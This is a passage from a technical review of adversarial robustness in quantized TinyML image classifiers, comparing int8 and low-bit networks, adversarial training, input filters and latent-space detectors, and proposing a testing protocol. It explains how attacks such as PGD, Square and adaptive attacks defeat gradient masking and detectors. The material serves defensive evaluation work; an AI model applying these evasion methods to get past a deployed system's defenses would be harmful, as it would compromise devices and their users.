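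Costa and Pinto also blame misaligned gradients. They converted the integer models back to floating point and measured the cosine similarity between these models' gradients and the original network's. It was 0.99 on the coffee images but 0.00 on CIFAR-10 and Visual Wake Words, even for int16, which means that the gradients were at right angles. The calculation may be faulty. Zero is hard to believe for an int16 network that differs so little from the original, and AutoAttack, which relies mostly on gradients, would probably not transfer so well if it were true.

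The direct attacks have a different problem. Square left the int8 network with 82.3% accuracy when it attacked that network directly, but examples built on the floating-point network brought it down to 29.9%. The int8 network is therefore vulnerable, and the direct attack failed to find the examples. This is gradient masking, and ZOO shows how it arises. ZOO estimates the gradient for input value i as

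∂f/∂xᵢ ≈ (f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)) / 2h

where f is a class score, h is a small change and eᵢ selects the value to change. If h is less than half a brightness step, both images round to the same integers, the two scores are equal and the estimate is zero. On the CIFAR-10 int8 network ZOO changed nothing at all, and accuracy stayed at 87.5%. When Costa and Pinto estimated gradients this way themselves, 70% of the entries were zero for the floating-point network, 73% for int16 and 88% for int8.

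### Are int8 images further from the boundary?

Costa and Pinto argue that lower precision also gives real protection, by increasing the average distance from an image to the nearest class boundary. Their main evidence is how much the direct attacks had to change the images. The Boundary attack fooled all three CIFAR-10 networks about equally often, but the average length of the change (the square root of the sum of squared changes) rose from 0.19 in floating point to 1.38 in int8. On the coffee images it rose from 7.15 to 25.56.

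Those lengths show how close the attack got to the original image, but the decision boundary can be much closer. After rounding, AutoAttack's examples change each CIFAR-10 value by at most one step, so their length is at most √3,072 / 255 ≈ 0.22. They still reduced the int8 network's accuracy from 87.5% to 9.8%. The decision boundary is therefore no more than 0.22 away for most images, and the Boundary attack's length of 1.38 mainly reflects how badly it searches a network whose output changes in jumps. *Breaking TinyML* studied the same question on int8 hardware in 2026.

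The PGD results fit the rule that quantization damps small perturbations and amplifies larger ones. On CIFAR-10 and the coffee images, accuracy in floating point and int16 fell smoothly and together as the perturbation budget grew. In int8 it held steady up to a threshold, then dropped in jumps. The evidence for damping is much stronger than the evidence for amplification. Transferred examples never did noticeably more damage to an undefended int8 network than to its floating-point original, though Square's examples did more damage to int8 than to int16 on two of the three tasks. The listed PGD budgets run from 0.0002 to 0.0008, at most a fifth of a brightness step. Int8 rounding should have removed such small changes entirely, so the budgets may be on a different scale.

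### Four ways of retraining

Costa and Pinto use PGD adversarial training, described earlier, with ten steps of 0.0008 and a budget of 0.008, or about two brightness levels. They compare it with three alternatives.

**Defensive distillation** (2016) trains one network normally, then trains a second on the first one's class probabilities instead of on the correct labels. It softens the probabilities by dividing the class scores z by a temperature T:

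pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Scores of 10, 5 and 0 give probabilities of 0.993, 0.007 and almost zero at T = 1, but 0.42, 0.33 and 0.25 at T = 20, the temperature used here. The softer targets are meant to make the second network less sensitive to small changes in its input. The temperature returns to 1 when the network is in use. A network that makes confident predictions at T = 20 has scores so far apart that its probabilities at T = 1 are almost exactly 0 or 1, and the gradient nearly vanishes. An attack that relies on the gradient can therefore miss adversarial examples that still exist.

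**Ensemble adversarial training** (2018) trains a network on adversarial examples built against other networks. The developer can generate these examples separately from training, which saves time on large datasets. But the examples aren't updated as the network's weights change, so training may never include the perturbations the network is most vulnerable to.

**Sinkhorn adversarial training** (2021) generates PGD examples against the current weights but uses them differently. It compares the network's representations of a batch of original images with its representations of the adversarial versions, and trains the network to bring the two sets together. The gap between sets a and b is the cost of moving one onto the other:

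W(a, b) = min over π: Σᵢⱼ πᵢⱼ · c(aᵢ, bⱼ)

Here πᵢⱼ is the share of the total that moves from point aᵢ to point bⱼ, and c is the cost of moving between them. Finding the cheapest plan exactly is slow. The Sinkhorn algorithm adds a term that favors spreading the movement over many pairs, which makes the problem solvable with simple repeated rescaling (50 rounds here). That term leaves a small cost even for identical sets, so the final measure subtracts it:

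S(a, b) = W(a, b) − ½W(a, a) − ½W(b, b)

Suppose the representations are points on a line, with two originals at 0 and 10 and their adversarial versions at 1 and 9. The plan with the smallest average distance moves 0 to 1 and 10 to 9, an average of 1. The plan and the distance would be the same if the attack had sent the image at 0 to 9 and the one at 10 to 1, because the measure compares whole sets. Training therefore still needs the class labels to keep each image in its proper place.

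### Results before and after int8 conversion

The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in percent, first in floating point and then in int8. The int8 results for AutoAttack and C&W (the version that limits the largest change to any pixel value) come from transferred attacks. Square was run directly on each undefended or retrained network. The filters in the last two rows work differently and are discussed below.

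| Defense | Clean | AutoAttack | C&W | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.3 → 87.5 | 7.1 → 9.8 | 0.0 → 5.6 | 6.1 → 82.3 |
| Defensive distillation | 82.9 → 82.6 | 65.1 → 65.7 | 0.0 → 5.0 | 71.0 → 85.5 |
| PGD adversarial training | 82.2 → 81.8 | 69.3 → 73.2 | 2.0 → 18.0 | 66.0 → 79.0 |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 85.8 → 85.6 | 5.3 → 8.2 | 0.0 → 4.0 | 6.5 → 66.0 |
| Sinkhorn adversarial training | – → 81.3 | 67.1 → 72.3 | 3.5 → 19.0 | 63.4 → 73.6 |
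| Feature Squeezing | 83.7 → 83.0 | 70.1 → 70.6 | 70.5 → 71.4 | 76.3 → 80.4 |
| Pixel Defend | 84.8 → 84.9 | 39.4 → 55.2 | 53.9 → 58.6 | 75.8 → 81.2 |

Costa and Pinto count a defense as successful if accuracy under attack stays within 20 points of the undefended network's clean accuracy, which means at least 67.5% on CIFAR-10. They report that every defense that succeeds in floating point also succeeds after conversion. The AutoAttack results are good evidence for this. Conversion raised the PGD-trained network's score by four points, and even if that rise comes entirely from imperfect transfer, the true int8 figure could still be close to the 69.3% in floating point. The high int8 scores under Square are much weaker evidence, because even the undefended network scores 82.3%.

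DeepFool's results help show which defenses made the networks more robust and which only hid their weaknesses. On CIFAR-10, the change needed to fool the floating-point network rose from 0.08 to 0.42 with PGD training and to 0.45 with Sinkhorn training. With distillation it was only 0.09, so the decision boundary had hardly moved, and the distilled network's 65% accuracy under AutoAttack is probably due to gradient masking. The PGD-trained int8 network nevertheless scored only 43.4% on DeepFool's transferred examples, while the undefended one scored 78.4%. PGD training had moved the boundary farther away, so DeepFool had to make larger changes, which survive rounding.

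The same contrast appears on the other two tasks. These are int8 accuracies, clean and under transferred AutoAttack, in percent:

| Defense | CIFAR-10 | Visual Wake Words | Coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5 / 9.8 | 91.0 / 2.2 | 97.0 / 9.5 |
| Defensive distillation | 82.6 / 65.7 | 82.9 / 69.7 | 95.0 / 91.8 |
| PGD adversarial training | 81.8 / 73.2 | 78.5 / 81.4 | 96.0 / 76.9 |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 85.6 / 8.2 | 74.8 / 2.3 | 97.4 / 10.4 |
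| Sinkhorn adversarial training | 81.3 / 72.3 | 77.9 / 78.3 | 95.1 / 75.5 |
| Feature Squeezing | 83.0 / 70.6 | 96.6 / 95.3 | 96.9 / 14.4 |

Costa and Pinto rate Sinkhorn training slightly above PGD training because it moves the decision boundary a little further. But under AutoAttack, PGD training does slightly better on all three tasks in int8. It lowers clean accuracy on Visual Wake Words by 12.5 points. The undefended int8 networks meet MLPerf Tiny's accuracy targets for CIFAR-10 and Visual Wake Words, but the PGD-trained ones miss both.

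Robustness drops quickly beyond AutoAttack's budget. C&W's largest change averaged about 0.02, or five brightness steps, against the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network, and accuracy fell to 2% in floating point and 18% in int8. Five steps is well above the two used in training but still below the standard eight. The 73.2% is therefore not comparable with the 50.5% that Pan and Yao measured for a PGD-trained ResNet-18 at eight steps, where this network would probably score much lower than 50.5%.

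Several figures are hard to interpret for other reasons. The PGD-trained Visual Wake Words network was more accurate under AutoAttack than on clean images, which cannot happen if both tests use the same images. Under GeoDA, the Sinkhorn-trained coffee network scored 93.6% in floating point, 6.4% in int16 and 86.8% in int8. The first two figures add up to exactly 100%, so one of them may be an error rate. One form of Square was supposed to limit the total change to an image to 1.0 on CIFAR-10, but it changed images by an average of 2.2 for the PGD-trained int8 network and 7.9 for the int16 one. Both networks scored lower than the floating-point version under that attack, but their images were also changed more.

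### Two filters in front of the network

Feature Squeezing can detect attacks by comparing the network's classifications of the original and simplified images. Here it seems to have served only as a filter, and the network classified just the simplified image. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the color depth to four bits for the floating-point network and smoothed each value over a 2×2 window. Four bits allow 16 levels, spaced 17 brightness steps apart. If an attack changes values by one step, about one in 17 moves to the next level, a change of 17 steps, and the rest stay at the same level.

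Pixel Defend uses PixelCNN, a generative network that estimates how likely each possible value of a pixel is, given the pixels before it. Pixel Defend goes through the image in order and replaces each value with the most likely one within a set range of the original. Costa and Pinto tested it only on CIFAR-10 because it was too resource-intensive for larger images, and it did worse than Feature Squeezing under most attacks.

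They describe filters as better than retraining against small perturbations, but they tested the two kinds of defense differently. They rebuilt the attacks for each retrained network but tested the filters only on examples built against the undefended network, which assumes an attacker who doesn't know the filter exists. Running Square against the filter and network together would have been a simple improvement, since Square needs only the class scores. Until someone does that, Feature Squeezing's 71.4% under C&W can't be fairly compared with PGD training's 18.0%.

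Even in this easy test, Feature Squeezing failed on the coffee images, with 14.4% accuracy under AutoAttack. The settings are a likelier cause than the one Costa and Pinto give, which is that larger images have more altered pixels. AutoAttack's budget was more than twice as large on the coffee images, and the filter was at its weakest, with a 2×2 window and a color depth of eight bits, which removes nothing from an ordinary 8-bit image. Smoothing is local, so it depends on how densely the attack alters each small window, and AutoAttack altered about nine in ten values or more on every task. On Visual Wake Words, the filter resisted every attack with the same color depth but a 6×6 window. Clean accuracy there rose from 91.3% to 97.0% in floating point, which is strange for blurring and may again mean that the tests used different images.

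### What the filters would cost on a chip

Costa and Pinto say they ran the experiments on two NUCLEO-L552ZE-Q boards from STMicroelectronics. But they give no memory, latency or energy figures for any defense, so their judgments about which defenses fit on a microcontroller are estimates.

Retraining leaves the network's size and speed unchanged, so there is little need to measure whether it suits a microcontroller. Converting the retrained networks to int8 lowered their clean accuracy by at most about 0.4 points. Pixel Defend is clearly unsuitable. PixelCNN, the model it uses, has more than two million parameters, so even in int8 it would fill the 2 MB of flash on the largest chip in the MicroNets comparison. A simple implementation also runs PixelCNN again for every value it replaces, or 3,072 times for one CIFAR-10 image.

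Feature Squeezing requires an intermediate amount of computation. Reducing the color depth can be a simple bit shift. Smoothing requires more computation, and Costa and Pinto consider it practical only on chips with signal-processing instructions or floating-point hardware. The Cortex-M4 and M7 have such instructions, but the cheaper Cortex-M0+ does not.

They suggest combining Feature Squeezing with PGD or Sinkhorn training at a "probably insignificant overhead". That seems right for CIFAR-10, where a filter with a 2×2 window reads 3,072 × 4 = 12,288 values, while ResNet-8 in its standard layout needs about 12.5 million multiplications. For Visual Wake Words, a filter with a 6×6 window reads 27,648 × 36, or about a million values, and finding the median of each 36 takes many comparisons. That could noticeably slow a small network.

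### Super-resolution as a filter

Super-resolution networks enlarge an image and fill in plausible detail. Earlier researchers used them to filter out attacks, on the theory that a network trained to produce natural images would replace an attacker's changes with natural detail. The usual network for this, EDSR, has 42 million parameters. In *Super-Efficient Super Resolution for Fast Adversarial Defense at the Edge*, Bhardwaj, Gope and colleagues (2021) asked whether a tiny network would be enough.

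The SESR network is large during training and small afterward. Each block expands a few channels into many and then reduces them again, with no nonlinear step in between. Two consecutive linear steps are equivalent to one, since W₂(W₁x) = (W₂W₁)x, so the developer can multiply their weight matrices after training. For example, a 3×3 convolution from 16 channels to 256, followed by a 1×1 convolution back to 16, has 36,864 + 4,096 = 40,960 weights. The combined convolution has 3 × 3 × 16 × 16 = 2,304 weights.

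They attacked MobileNetV2 at ε = 8/255 on 5,000 images that it classified correctly when unaltered. Before enlarging, the filter also compressed each image as a JPEG and removed noise. The table gives accuracy under attack, where APGD is the version of PGD in AutoAttack:

| Enlargement | Parameters | Multiplications per image | FGSM | PGD | APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | – | – | 3.4% | 6.0% | 30.8% |
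| Repeating pixels | – | – | 10.1% | 15.9% | 21.1% |
| SESR-M2 | 10,600 | 0.95 billion | 19.6% | 34.7% | 43.8% |
| FSRCNN | 24,300 | 5.8 billion | 19.8% | 35.0% | 44.0% |
| EDSR | 42 million | 3,400 billion | 17.0% | 32.5% | 40.3% |

The smallest network does as well as one with about 4,000 times as many parameters, so size isn't what makes this filter work. Its effectiveness is harder to judge, because at least two of the attacks were probably not working properly. Without a filter, one-step FGSM did more damage than PGD, and APGD did the least, although it should be the strongest of the three. The attacker also had full knowledge of the classifier but none of the filter. On a microcontroller, both would be stored in the same flash memory, and someone who could read out one could usually read out the other.

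SESR-M2's weights would take only about 11 KB in int8, but it applies every weight at every pixel. Bhardwaj and colleagues enlarge images from 299×299 to 598×598, and each enlarged image takes 1.07 MB, twice the SRAM of the largest chip in the MicroNets comparison. On a 32×32 image, SESR-M2 would need 10,608 × 1,024 ≈ 10.9 million multiplications, almost as many as ResNet-8. Quadrupling the number of pixels would also raise the classifier's multiplications from 12.5 to 50 million. The total of 61 million is almost five times the original, enough to cut the coin-cell life in the earlier example from 94 days to about 19. Together, the input and output of one 16-channel layer at 64×64 would also fill all 128 KB of the STM32F446RE's SRAM.

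Bhardwaj and colleagues targeted a different device, the Arm Ethos-U55, a neural-network accelerator that sits beside a Cortex-M processor. The filter and classifier together processed nearly three times as many images per second with SESR as with FSRCNN. That figure comes from Arm's performance estimator, not from a test on a board.

### Eight bits and three bits

Costa and Pinto found that the gains from adversarial training survive conversion to int8, while Song and colleagues found that quantization ruins adversarially trained networks. The most likely explanation is the number of bits, since Song's group rounded weights to three bits, which causes far larger errors than int8 does. Clean accuracy, which imperfect attacks can't distort, supports this explanation. It fell by 67.5 points at three bits but by only 0.4 at eight. Costa and Pinto report that the damage in the earlier work appeared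 below five bits.

Precision probably also explains part of an older disagreement over whether quantization makes networks easier to attack. Lin, Gan and Han reported that it does, based on activations with five bits or fewer, while a 2020 study of 8-bit networks in a TensorFlow Lite format found them more robust than the originals. Costa and Pinto point out that the studies also used different quantization rules, aimed at different hardware.

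The size of the attack may also matter. Against attacks of one brightness step, an adversarially trained network has some margin, so small rounding errors may not cause misclassifications. At eight steps, many more images are close to the limit of what the network can resist, so the same rounding errors could cause more of them to be misclassified. Testing one network at eight, six, five, four and three bits, against attacks of one to eight steps, would separate the effect of attack size from that of bit width.

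Even then, the results would apply only to images. Costa and Pinto left out MLPerf Tiny's two sound tasks because altered images are easier to inspect, and they made all their changes digitally rather than in front of a sensor. A keyword detector typically converts sound into a spectrogram before passing it to the network, so an attacker who plays a sound needs a change that still works after the microphone, the conversion and the rounding.

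## Whether the apparent robustness of 8-bit models is real

Researchers disagree about whether quantization makes a network harder to attack. *Investigating the Impact of Quantization on Adversarial Robustness*, a 2024 workshop paper, calls the existing results inconsistent. Even within Costa and Pinto's tests, some direct attacks barely affected undefended int8 networks, while adversarial examples transferred from other networks fooled them easily. Rounding can cause this pattern by making adversarial examples hard to find, even though they still exist.

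### Zero slope on every step

Rounding turns a smooth curve into a staircase. The slope is zero on each step and undefined at the jumps, so a gradient-based attack has no direction to follow.

If int8 stores an image in steps of 1/255 with a zero point of −128, a pixel value of 100/255 is stored as −28. Raising the pixel by a quarter of a step leaves the stored value at −28, so an attacker who measures the slope from that change gets zero, but raising the pixel by 8/255 changes the stored value to −20.

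The same thing happens across a whole image. In the very simple network described earlier, changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 still moves the total by 0.96 when the inputs are 8-bit, although the measured gradient is zero for every value. If an adversarial image contains fractions of a step, rounding shifts each value by at most half a step, which is a sixteenth of the budget.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, replace the staircase function with a smooth approximation on the backward pass. The straight-through estimator that Lin, Gan and Han used is the simplest version of this. The resulting gradient is inexact, but over many steps it is usually good enough to find an adversarial example.

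### Scores too far apart

Low precision can also hide gradients by pushing the class scores far apart, as defensive distillation does. Suppose a network gives three classes scores of 120, 10 and 0, and the first class is correct. The second class gets a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁸ and the third an even smaller one, so 32-bit floating point stores both as zero. For each score, the gradient of the standard loss is the class's probability minus its target, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. All three differences are therefore zero, and the attack has no gradient to use.

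*Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks* (Gupta and Ajanthan, 2020) fixes this by multiplying all the scores by a constant before computing the loss. With a constant of 0.01, the probabilities become 0.61, 0.20 and 0.18. The order of the classes stays the same, so the network's predictions don't change, but the gradient is now useful.

They tested ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with PGD at 8/255. The table gives accuracy under attack, in percent, using the stronger of their two ways of choosing the constant:

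| Network | Standard PGD | PGD with rescaled scores |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, floating point | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary, 1-bit weights | 27.0 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary, 1-bit weights and activations | 8.6 | 0.0 |
| Adversarially trained, floating point | 48.7 | 47.2 |
| Adversarially trained, 1-bit weights (three methods) | 41.3–42.8 | 39.3–42.1 |

The apparent robustness of the ordinary 1-bit networks was entirely gradient masking. Repeating standard PGD from 20 random starts still left the network with 1-bit weights at 17.9% accuracy, so restarts did not make up for the bad gradient. The Square attack, which uses no gradients, reduced accuracy to 0.4%. The adversarially trained networks lost at most about two points, so most of their measured robustness held up under the better attack.

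### Earlier tests at one to four bits

Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2019), in *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks*, separated the effect of rounding weights from that of rounding activations. They trained convolutional networks at one to four bits, without any defense, and attacked them in five ways. These are their CIFAR-10 accuracies, in percent:

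| Network | Clean | FGSM | BIM | C&W | SPSA | ZOO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floating point | 89 | 12 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4-bit weights only | 88 | 19 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 4-bit weights and activations | 88 | 18 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 73 |
| 2-bit weights and activations | 87 | 19 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 83 |
| 1-bit weights and activations | 79 | 66 | 66 | 11 | 16 | 56 |

(BIM is PGD without the random start. SPSA estimates the gradient from the class scores, as ZOO does, but changes all the input values at once. FGSM, BIM and SPSA had a budget of about 0.03.)

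The 4-bit network looks robust against ZOO, but SPSA fools it every time with the same kind of access. ZOO changes one input value at a time, which often leaves every activation on the same rounding step. SPSA changes all the values together, which is more likely to move some activations to a new step. Rounding only the weights had little effect, because the output still changes smoothly with the input. Gupta and Ajanthan's network with 1-bit weights did mask gradients, but its scores caused the masking. Standard int8 software rounds activations as well as weights, so masking is a concern for int8 models.

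When ZOO did fool the 2-bit network, it needed much smaller changes than on the floating-point network, with an average length of 0.13 compared with 0.72. Bernhard and colleagues suggest that ZOO follows the true gradient better than C&W does where both succeed. A simpler explanation is that ZOO fooled the 2-bit network on only about 4% of the images, probably the ones closest to a class boundary.

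Bernhard and colleagues also found that adversarial examples transferred poorly between bit widths, and tried to use this as a defense. Five networks, from 1-bit to floating point, classify each image, and the system answers only if at least four agree. On CIFAR-10 it answered for 87% of clean images, with 90% accuracy. It rejected or correctly classified 60% of the C&W examples built on the floating-point network. A microcontroller would have to store and run all five networks, and Bernhard and colleagues acknowledge that the defense is useless against an attacker who knows how it works.

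### From low-bit networks to devices

Bernhard and colleagues did not test 8-bit models, and they left the input and final layers unquantized. In a small test reported in *Integer-arithmetic-only Certified Robustness for Quantized Neural Networks*, Lin, Lou and colleagues built PGD attacks on a floating-point network for 100 CIFAR-10 images and ran them on both that network and its int8 version. Accuracy fell in both, slightly less in int8. Preuveneers, Verheyen and colleagues (2023), in *On the adversarial robustness of full integer quantized TinyML models*, studied robustness in models that use integers throughout, the format that suits microcontrollers best.

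In *Enhancing TinyML Security*, Shah, Govindarajulu and colleagues (2024) built FGSM examples on a PC and tested them on a digit classifier on a Raspberry Pi, a small Linux computer, and a gesture classifier on an ESP32 microcontroller. On the Raspberry Pi, the attack succeeded on 4.3% of digits at a budget of 0.03 and 67.9% at 0.31. On the ESP32, it succeeded on 31.4% of gestures at 0.1 and 95.8% at 0.9. The results at the largest of these budgets matched those on the PC.

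Shah and colleagues' results show that moving a model to a small device does not protect it, but they are weak evidence about int8 because the paper doesn't state the precision of the deployed models. Their copy of the gesture model has 38,000 parameters and takes up 84 KB on the ESP32, or about 2.2 bytes per parameter, so its weights were probably not 8-bit.

### Int8 and floating point under the same attack

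*Breaking TinyML* provides the most useful comparison. Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues attacked MLPerf Tiny's ResNet for CIFAR-10 and its MobileNetV1 for Visual Wake Words, assuming an attacker who sees only the model's final decisions. For their transfer attacks, they trained a floating-point stand-in to imitate those decisions. The stand-in has ordinary gradients, which the target's rounding can't hide.

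The table gives accuracy before and after the attack, in percent, at a budget of 8/255:

| Task | Attack | Int8 | Floating point |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 85.3 → 38.0 | 84.8 → 40.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 85.3 → 50.0 | 84.8 → 51.1 |
| Visual Wake Words | PGD | 86.1 → 75.7 | 86.5 → 74.4 |
| Visual Wake Words | FGSM | 86.1 → 73.4 | 86.5 → 75.5 |

Int8 gave no clear protection. PGD lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by 47.3 points in int8 and 44.6 in floating point. The other differences between the two formats are smaller and vary in direction. With 1,000 test images, an accuracy near 40% has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so differences this small could easily be chance. These results offer little support for the claim in *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) that transfer attacks often work better against quantized networks than against full-precision ones.

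Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues also compare their 47.3-point drop with 19.7 points for the best gray-box attack on int8. This doesn't rank the attacks fairly, because the gray-box figures come from Costa and Pinto, who used different limits. One version of their Square attack could change each value by only about 0.01, a third of the budget for the 47.3-point attack. The 19.7-point drop came from another version, which limited the total change and altered some values by as much as 0.22. Costa and Pinto's black-box results show larger drops, of 74.5 and 81 points.

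Their attack does about equally well in int8 and floating point, but the gray-box attacks Square and ZOO do far less damage in int8. Their attack therefore beats the gray-box attacks only in int8, and they conclude from this that it exploits weaknesses specific to quantized hardware. The results are better evidence that int8 hampers some attacks than that it adds a new weakness.

The 38.0% is also only an upper limit on robust accuracy. Costa and Pinto's transferred AutoAttack examples reduced a similar int8 network's accuracy to 9.8% with changes of about one brightness step, and Ye and colleagues' ordinary ResNets scored zero under white-box PGD at 8/255. An undefended int8 network probably has almost no real robustness at this budget.

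The small drop on Visual Wake Words needs a different explanation, and a poor stand-in seems more likely than the cause Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues suggest, which is that a single boundary between two classes is harder to cross. Costa and Pinto's transferred AutoAttack left their int8 network for the same two-class task with only 2.2% accuracy. The best stand-in agreed with the int8 target on about 82% of images, but two networks guessing at random between two equally common classes would agree on 50%. On CIFAR-10, where chance agreement is only 10%, the stand-ins agreed with the target on about 83%.

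### No defended model among the targets

None of the models attacked in *Breaking TinyML* had adversarial training, so the study doesn't show how accurate such a model stays in int8 under attacks with a budget of eight brightness steps, or whether attacks built on a model that imitates its decisions would work against it. Costa and Pinto's PGD-trained int8 network kept 73.2% accuracy under AutoAttack, but the attack budget was only about one brightness step.

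Gupta and Ajanthan's results are somewhat encouraging. At the full eight steps, their adversarially trained networks with 1-bit weights were only about 5 to 8 points less robust than the floating-point version, and int8 weights should reduce robustness less. However, those networks were full-width ResNet-18s, and their activations stayed in floating point.

Adversarial training does not prevent masking, either. The adversarially trained 2-bit ResNet-18 from *Defensive Quantization* used ReLU6, which limits activations to between 0 and 6. In an appendix, Lin, Gan and Han compare it with a version that used tanh, a function that flattens out at both ends:

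| Activation | Clean | White-box attack | Black-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanh | 81.6% | 71.0% | 61.6% |
| ReLU6 | 79.0% | 48.9% | 59.4% |

A white-box attacker can always use the black-box examples, so the tanh network's true robust accuracy must be below 71.0%. With ReLU6, the white-box attack is stronger than the black-box attack, as it should be. A developer who compared only the white-box scores would have chosen the tanh network for its 22-point advantage, which came largely from a flawed test.

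### How to test an integer model

These failures suggest four requirements for testing a defended int8 model:

1. Build attacks on the floating-point original at the full budget, round them to whole brightness steps and run them on the integer model. The developer has the original, so there is no need to rely on an imperfect stand-in.
2. Attack a simulated copy of the integer model, with its real rounding on the forward pass and a substitute gradient on the backward pass. Rescale the class scores if the probabilities are almost exactly 0 or 1.
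3. Attack the integer model itself without gradients, using changes large enough to cross rounding steps. Square and SPSA are better choices than ZOO. If the model outputs probabilities in int8, it can't show changes much smaller than 1/256, so the attack should use finer scores where they are available.
4. Count an image as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack.

Counting an image as robust only if it survives every attack can change the result considerably. If 380 of 1,000 images survive the transferred attack and 600 survive Square, but only 300 survive both, robust accuracy is at most 30%.

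The developer should also check that the attacks are working. More steps should not make an attack weaker, and white-box attacks should do at least as well as transferred ones. If accuracy stays well above chance at a budget of 0.5, which is enough to turn every image gray, the attack has failed. No single check is enough, since in Gupta and Ajanthan's 1-bit networks, raising the budget did not reveal masking but adding steps and trying transferred examples did.

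Two cases need extra tests. If a network still rounds at random when in use, the attack has to average gradients over many runs. The Glasgow ternary network seems to round at random only during training. If an attacker could put a sticker in view of the camera, the tests should include patches, because these still transfer well between bit widths, as *TriQDef* (2026) also reports.

Most of this testing can run on a PC. At 100 ms per inference, 5,000 queries for each of 1,000 images would take a microcontroller almost six days. A simulator is a fair substitute if it produces the same integers as the chip. The developer can check this by running a sample of clean and adversarial images on the board.

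Certification proves a limit on what any attack can do, so its result doesn't depend on how strong the tested attacks are. Lin, Lou and colleagues do this with integer arithmetic. They add random integer noise to many copies of an input and choose the class that the network predicts most often. If that class wins by a wide enough margin, no change below a calculated total size can alter the result, apart from a small chance of sampling error. Their method ran four to five times as fast as the floating-point equivalent on PCs and mobile devices. But the guarantee applies only to the combined vote, so a microcontroller would have to run the network many times per input. With 100 copies, the coin cell that lasted 94 days in the earlier example would last less than a day.

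## Detecting attacks from a network's internal representations

A classifier assigns a class to every input, but a device can also reject inputs. A latent-space detector examines the intermediate values a network computes before its answer, and rejects inputs whose values are unusual for the predicted class. For example, if an altered image of a 3 makes the network answer "8", the network's early layers may still produce values similar to those for other 3s.

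### Encoders and nearest neighbors

In *Deep Latent Defence*, Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues (2019) combined a detector of this kind with adversarial training. They first trained a convolutional classifier on PGD examples and froze its weights, then attached encoders to its early layers. Each encoder compresses a layer's output into an encoding of 10 numbers for MNIST or 100 for SVHN.

The encoding has to keep the information that identifies the class. During training, a decoder therefore expands it back to the layer's original size and feeds it to the rest of the frozen classifier, which gives the usual classification loss, J_CE. The encodings of each class also have to lie close together. For this, Zizzo and colleagues add a contrastive loss on pairs of images:

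J_c = (1 − Y) · ½D² + Y · ½ max(0, 1 − D)²

D is the distance between the two encodings, and Y is 0 if the images belong to the same class and 1 if they don't. Two images of the same class at a distance of 0.4 add 0.08 to the loss, so training pulls them together. Two images of different classes at that distance add 0.18, so training pushes them apart until they are at least 1 apart. The total loss is J_CE + J_c. This stage of training also uses adversarial examples.

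The finished detector keeps the encoders, discards the decoders and stores the encodings of the training images that the network classifies correctly. For a new input, it finds the ten nearest stored encodings at each encoder and counts how many have a different label from the network's prediction. With three encoders, the total runs from 0 to 30. The detector rejects the input if the total exceeds a threshold, which Zizzo and colleagues set using 750 images from the test set.

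### Results with and without the detector

The MNIST classifier had four convolutional layers and three encoders, and the SVHN classifier had eight layers and two encoders. PGD, FGSM and the adaptive attack had perturbation budgets of 0.3 on MNIST and 0.05 (about 13 brightness steps) on SVHN. In the "with detector" column, an image counts as safe if the network classifies it correctly or the detector rejects it. The last column, calculated from the other two, gives the share of the network's errors that the detector caught.

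| Data | Attack | Network alone | With detector | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | FGSM | 95.6% | 98.4% | 63% |
| MNIST | PGD | 91.2% | 97.6% | 72% |
| MNIST | C&W | 11.7% | 96.1% | 96% |
| MNIST | Adaptive | 92.7% | 95.6% | 40% |
| SVHN | FGSM | 65.6% | 94.6% | 84% |
| SVHN | PGD | 22.6% | 79.7% | 74% |
| SVHN | C&W | 3.2% | 99.4% | 99% |
| SVHN | Adaptive | 28.9% | 51.3% | 32% |

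The detector helps most against C&W (the version that limits the total change to the input), because adversarial training with PGD does little against it. But the C&W attacker didn't know that the detector existed.

Only the adaptive attack targeted both the network and the detector. It starts from a PGD example that already fools the network, then changes the image so that its encodings move closer to the average encoding of the wrong class. On SVHN, the detector caught less than a third of the resulting errors. The network and detector together still did much better than the network alone, but about half of the attacked images were misclassified without being detected.

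This attack also tries to bring an image near the class average, which is not necessary to pass the check. The image only needs enough neighbors with the wrong label. Zizzo and colleagues did not try an adaptive version of C&W either, although the detector appears to contribute most against C&W.

The detector rejected 1.96% of unaltered MNIST images and 10.02% of unaltered SVHN images. A sensor that classifies one image every ten seconds processes 8,640 a day, so at these rates it would raise about 170 or 870 false alarms a day. The rates are 0.98% and 6.04% without the images that the network would have misclassified anyway.

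A detector with fewer encoders might work almost as well. On SVHN, the first encoder alone caught C&W examples amounting to 94.1% of the test images, with 6.7% false alarms. Adding the second encoder raised detection to 96.2% and false alarms to 10.0%. Zizzo and colleagues found that encoders on deeper layers helped less, because an adversarial image's representation looks more like its target class in those layers.

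### Would it fit on a microcontroller?

The original store would not fit in the 2 MB of flash on the largest chip in the MicroNets comparison. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so storing 10 four-byte numbers per image from each of three encoders takes up to 7.2 MB. SVHN's standard training set has 73,257 images, and storing 100 such numbers per image from each of two encoders takes up to 58.6 MB.

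The figures below are illustrative arithmetic, not measurements. They assume one encoder that produces 32 numbers:

| Store | Bytes per number | Memory | Multiplications per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 encodings | 4 | 6.4 MB | 1,600,000 |
| 1,000 encodings | 1 | 32 KB | 32,000 |
| 10 class averages | 1 | 320 bytes | 320 |

Each encoding also needs a byte for its label. The largest store needs too much memory but not too much computation, since ResNet-8 itself needs about 12.5 million multiplications per image.

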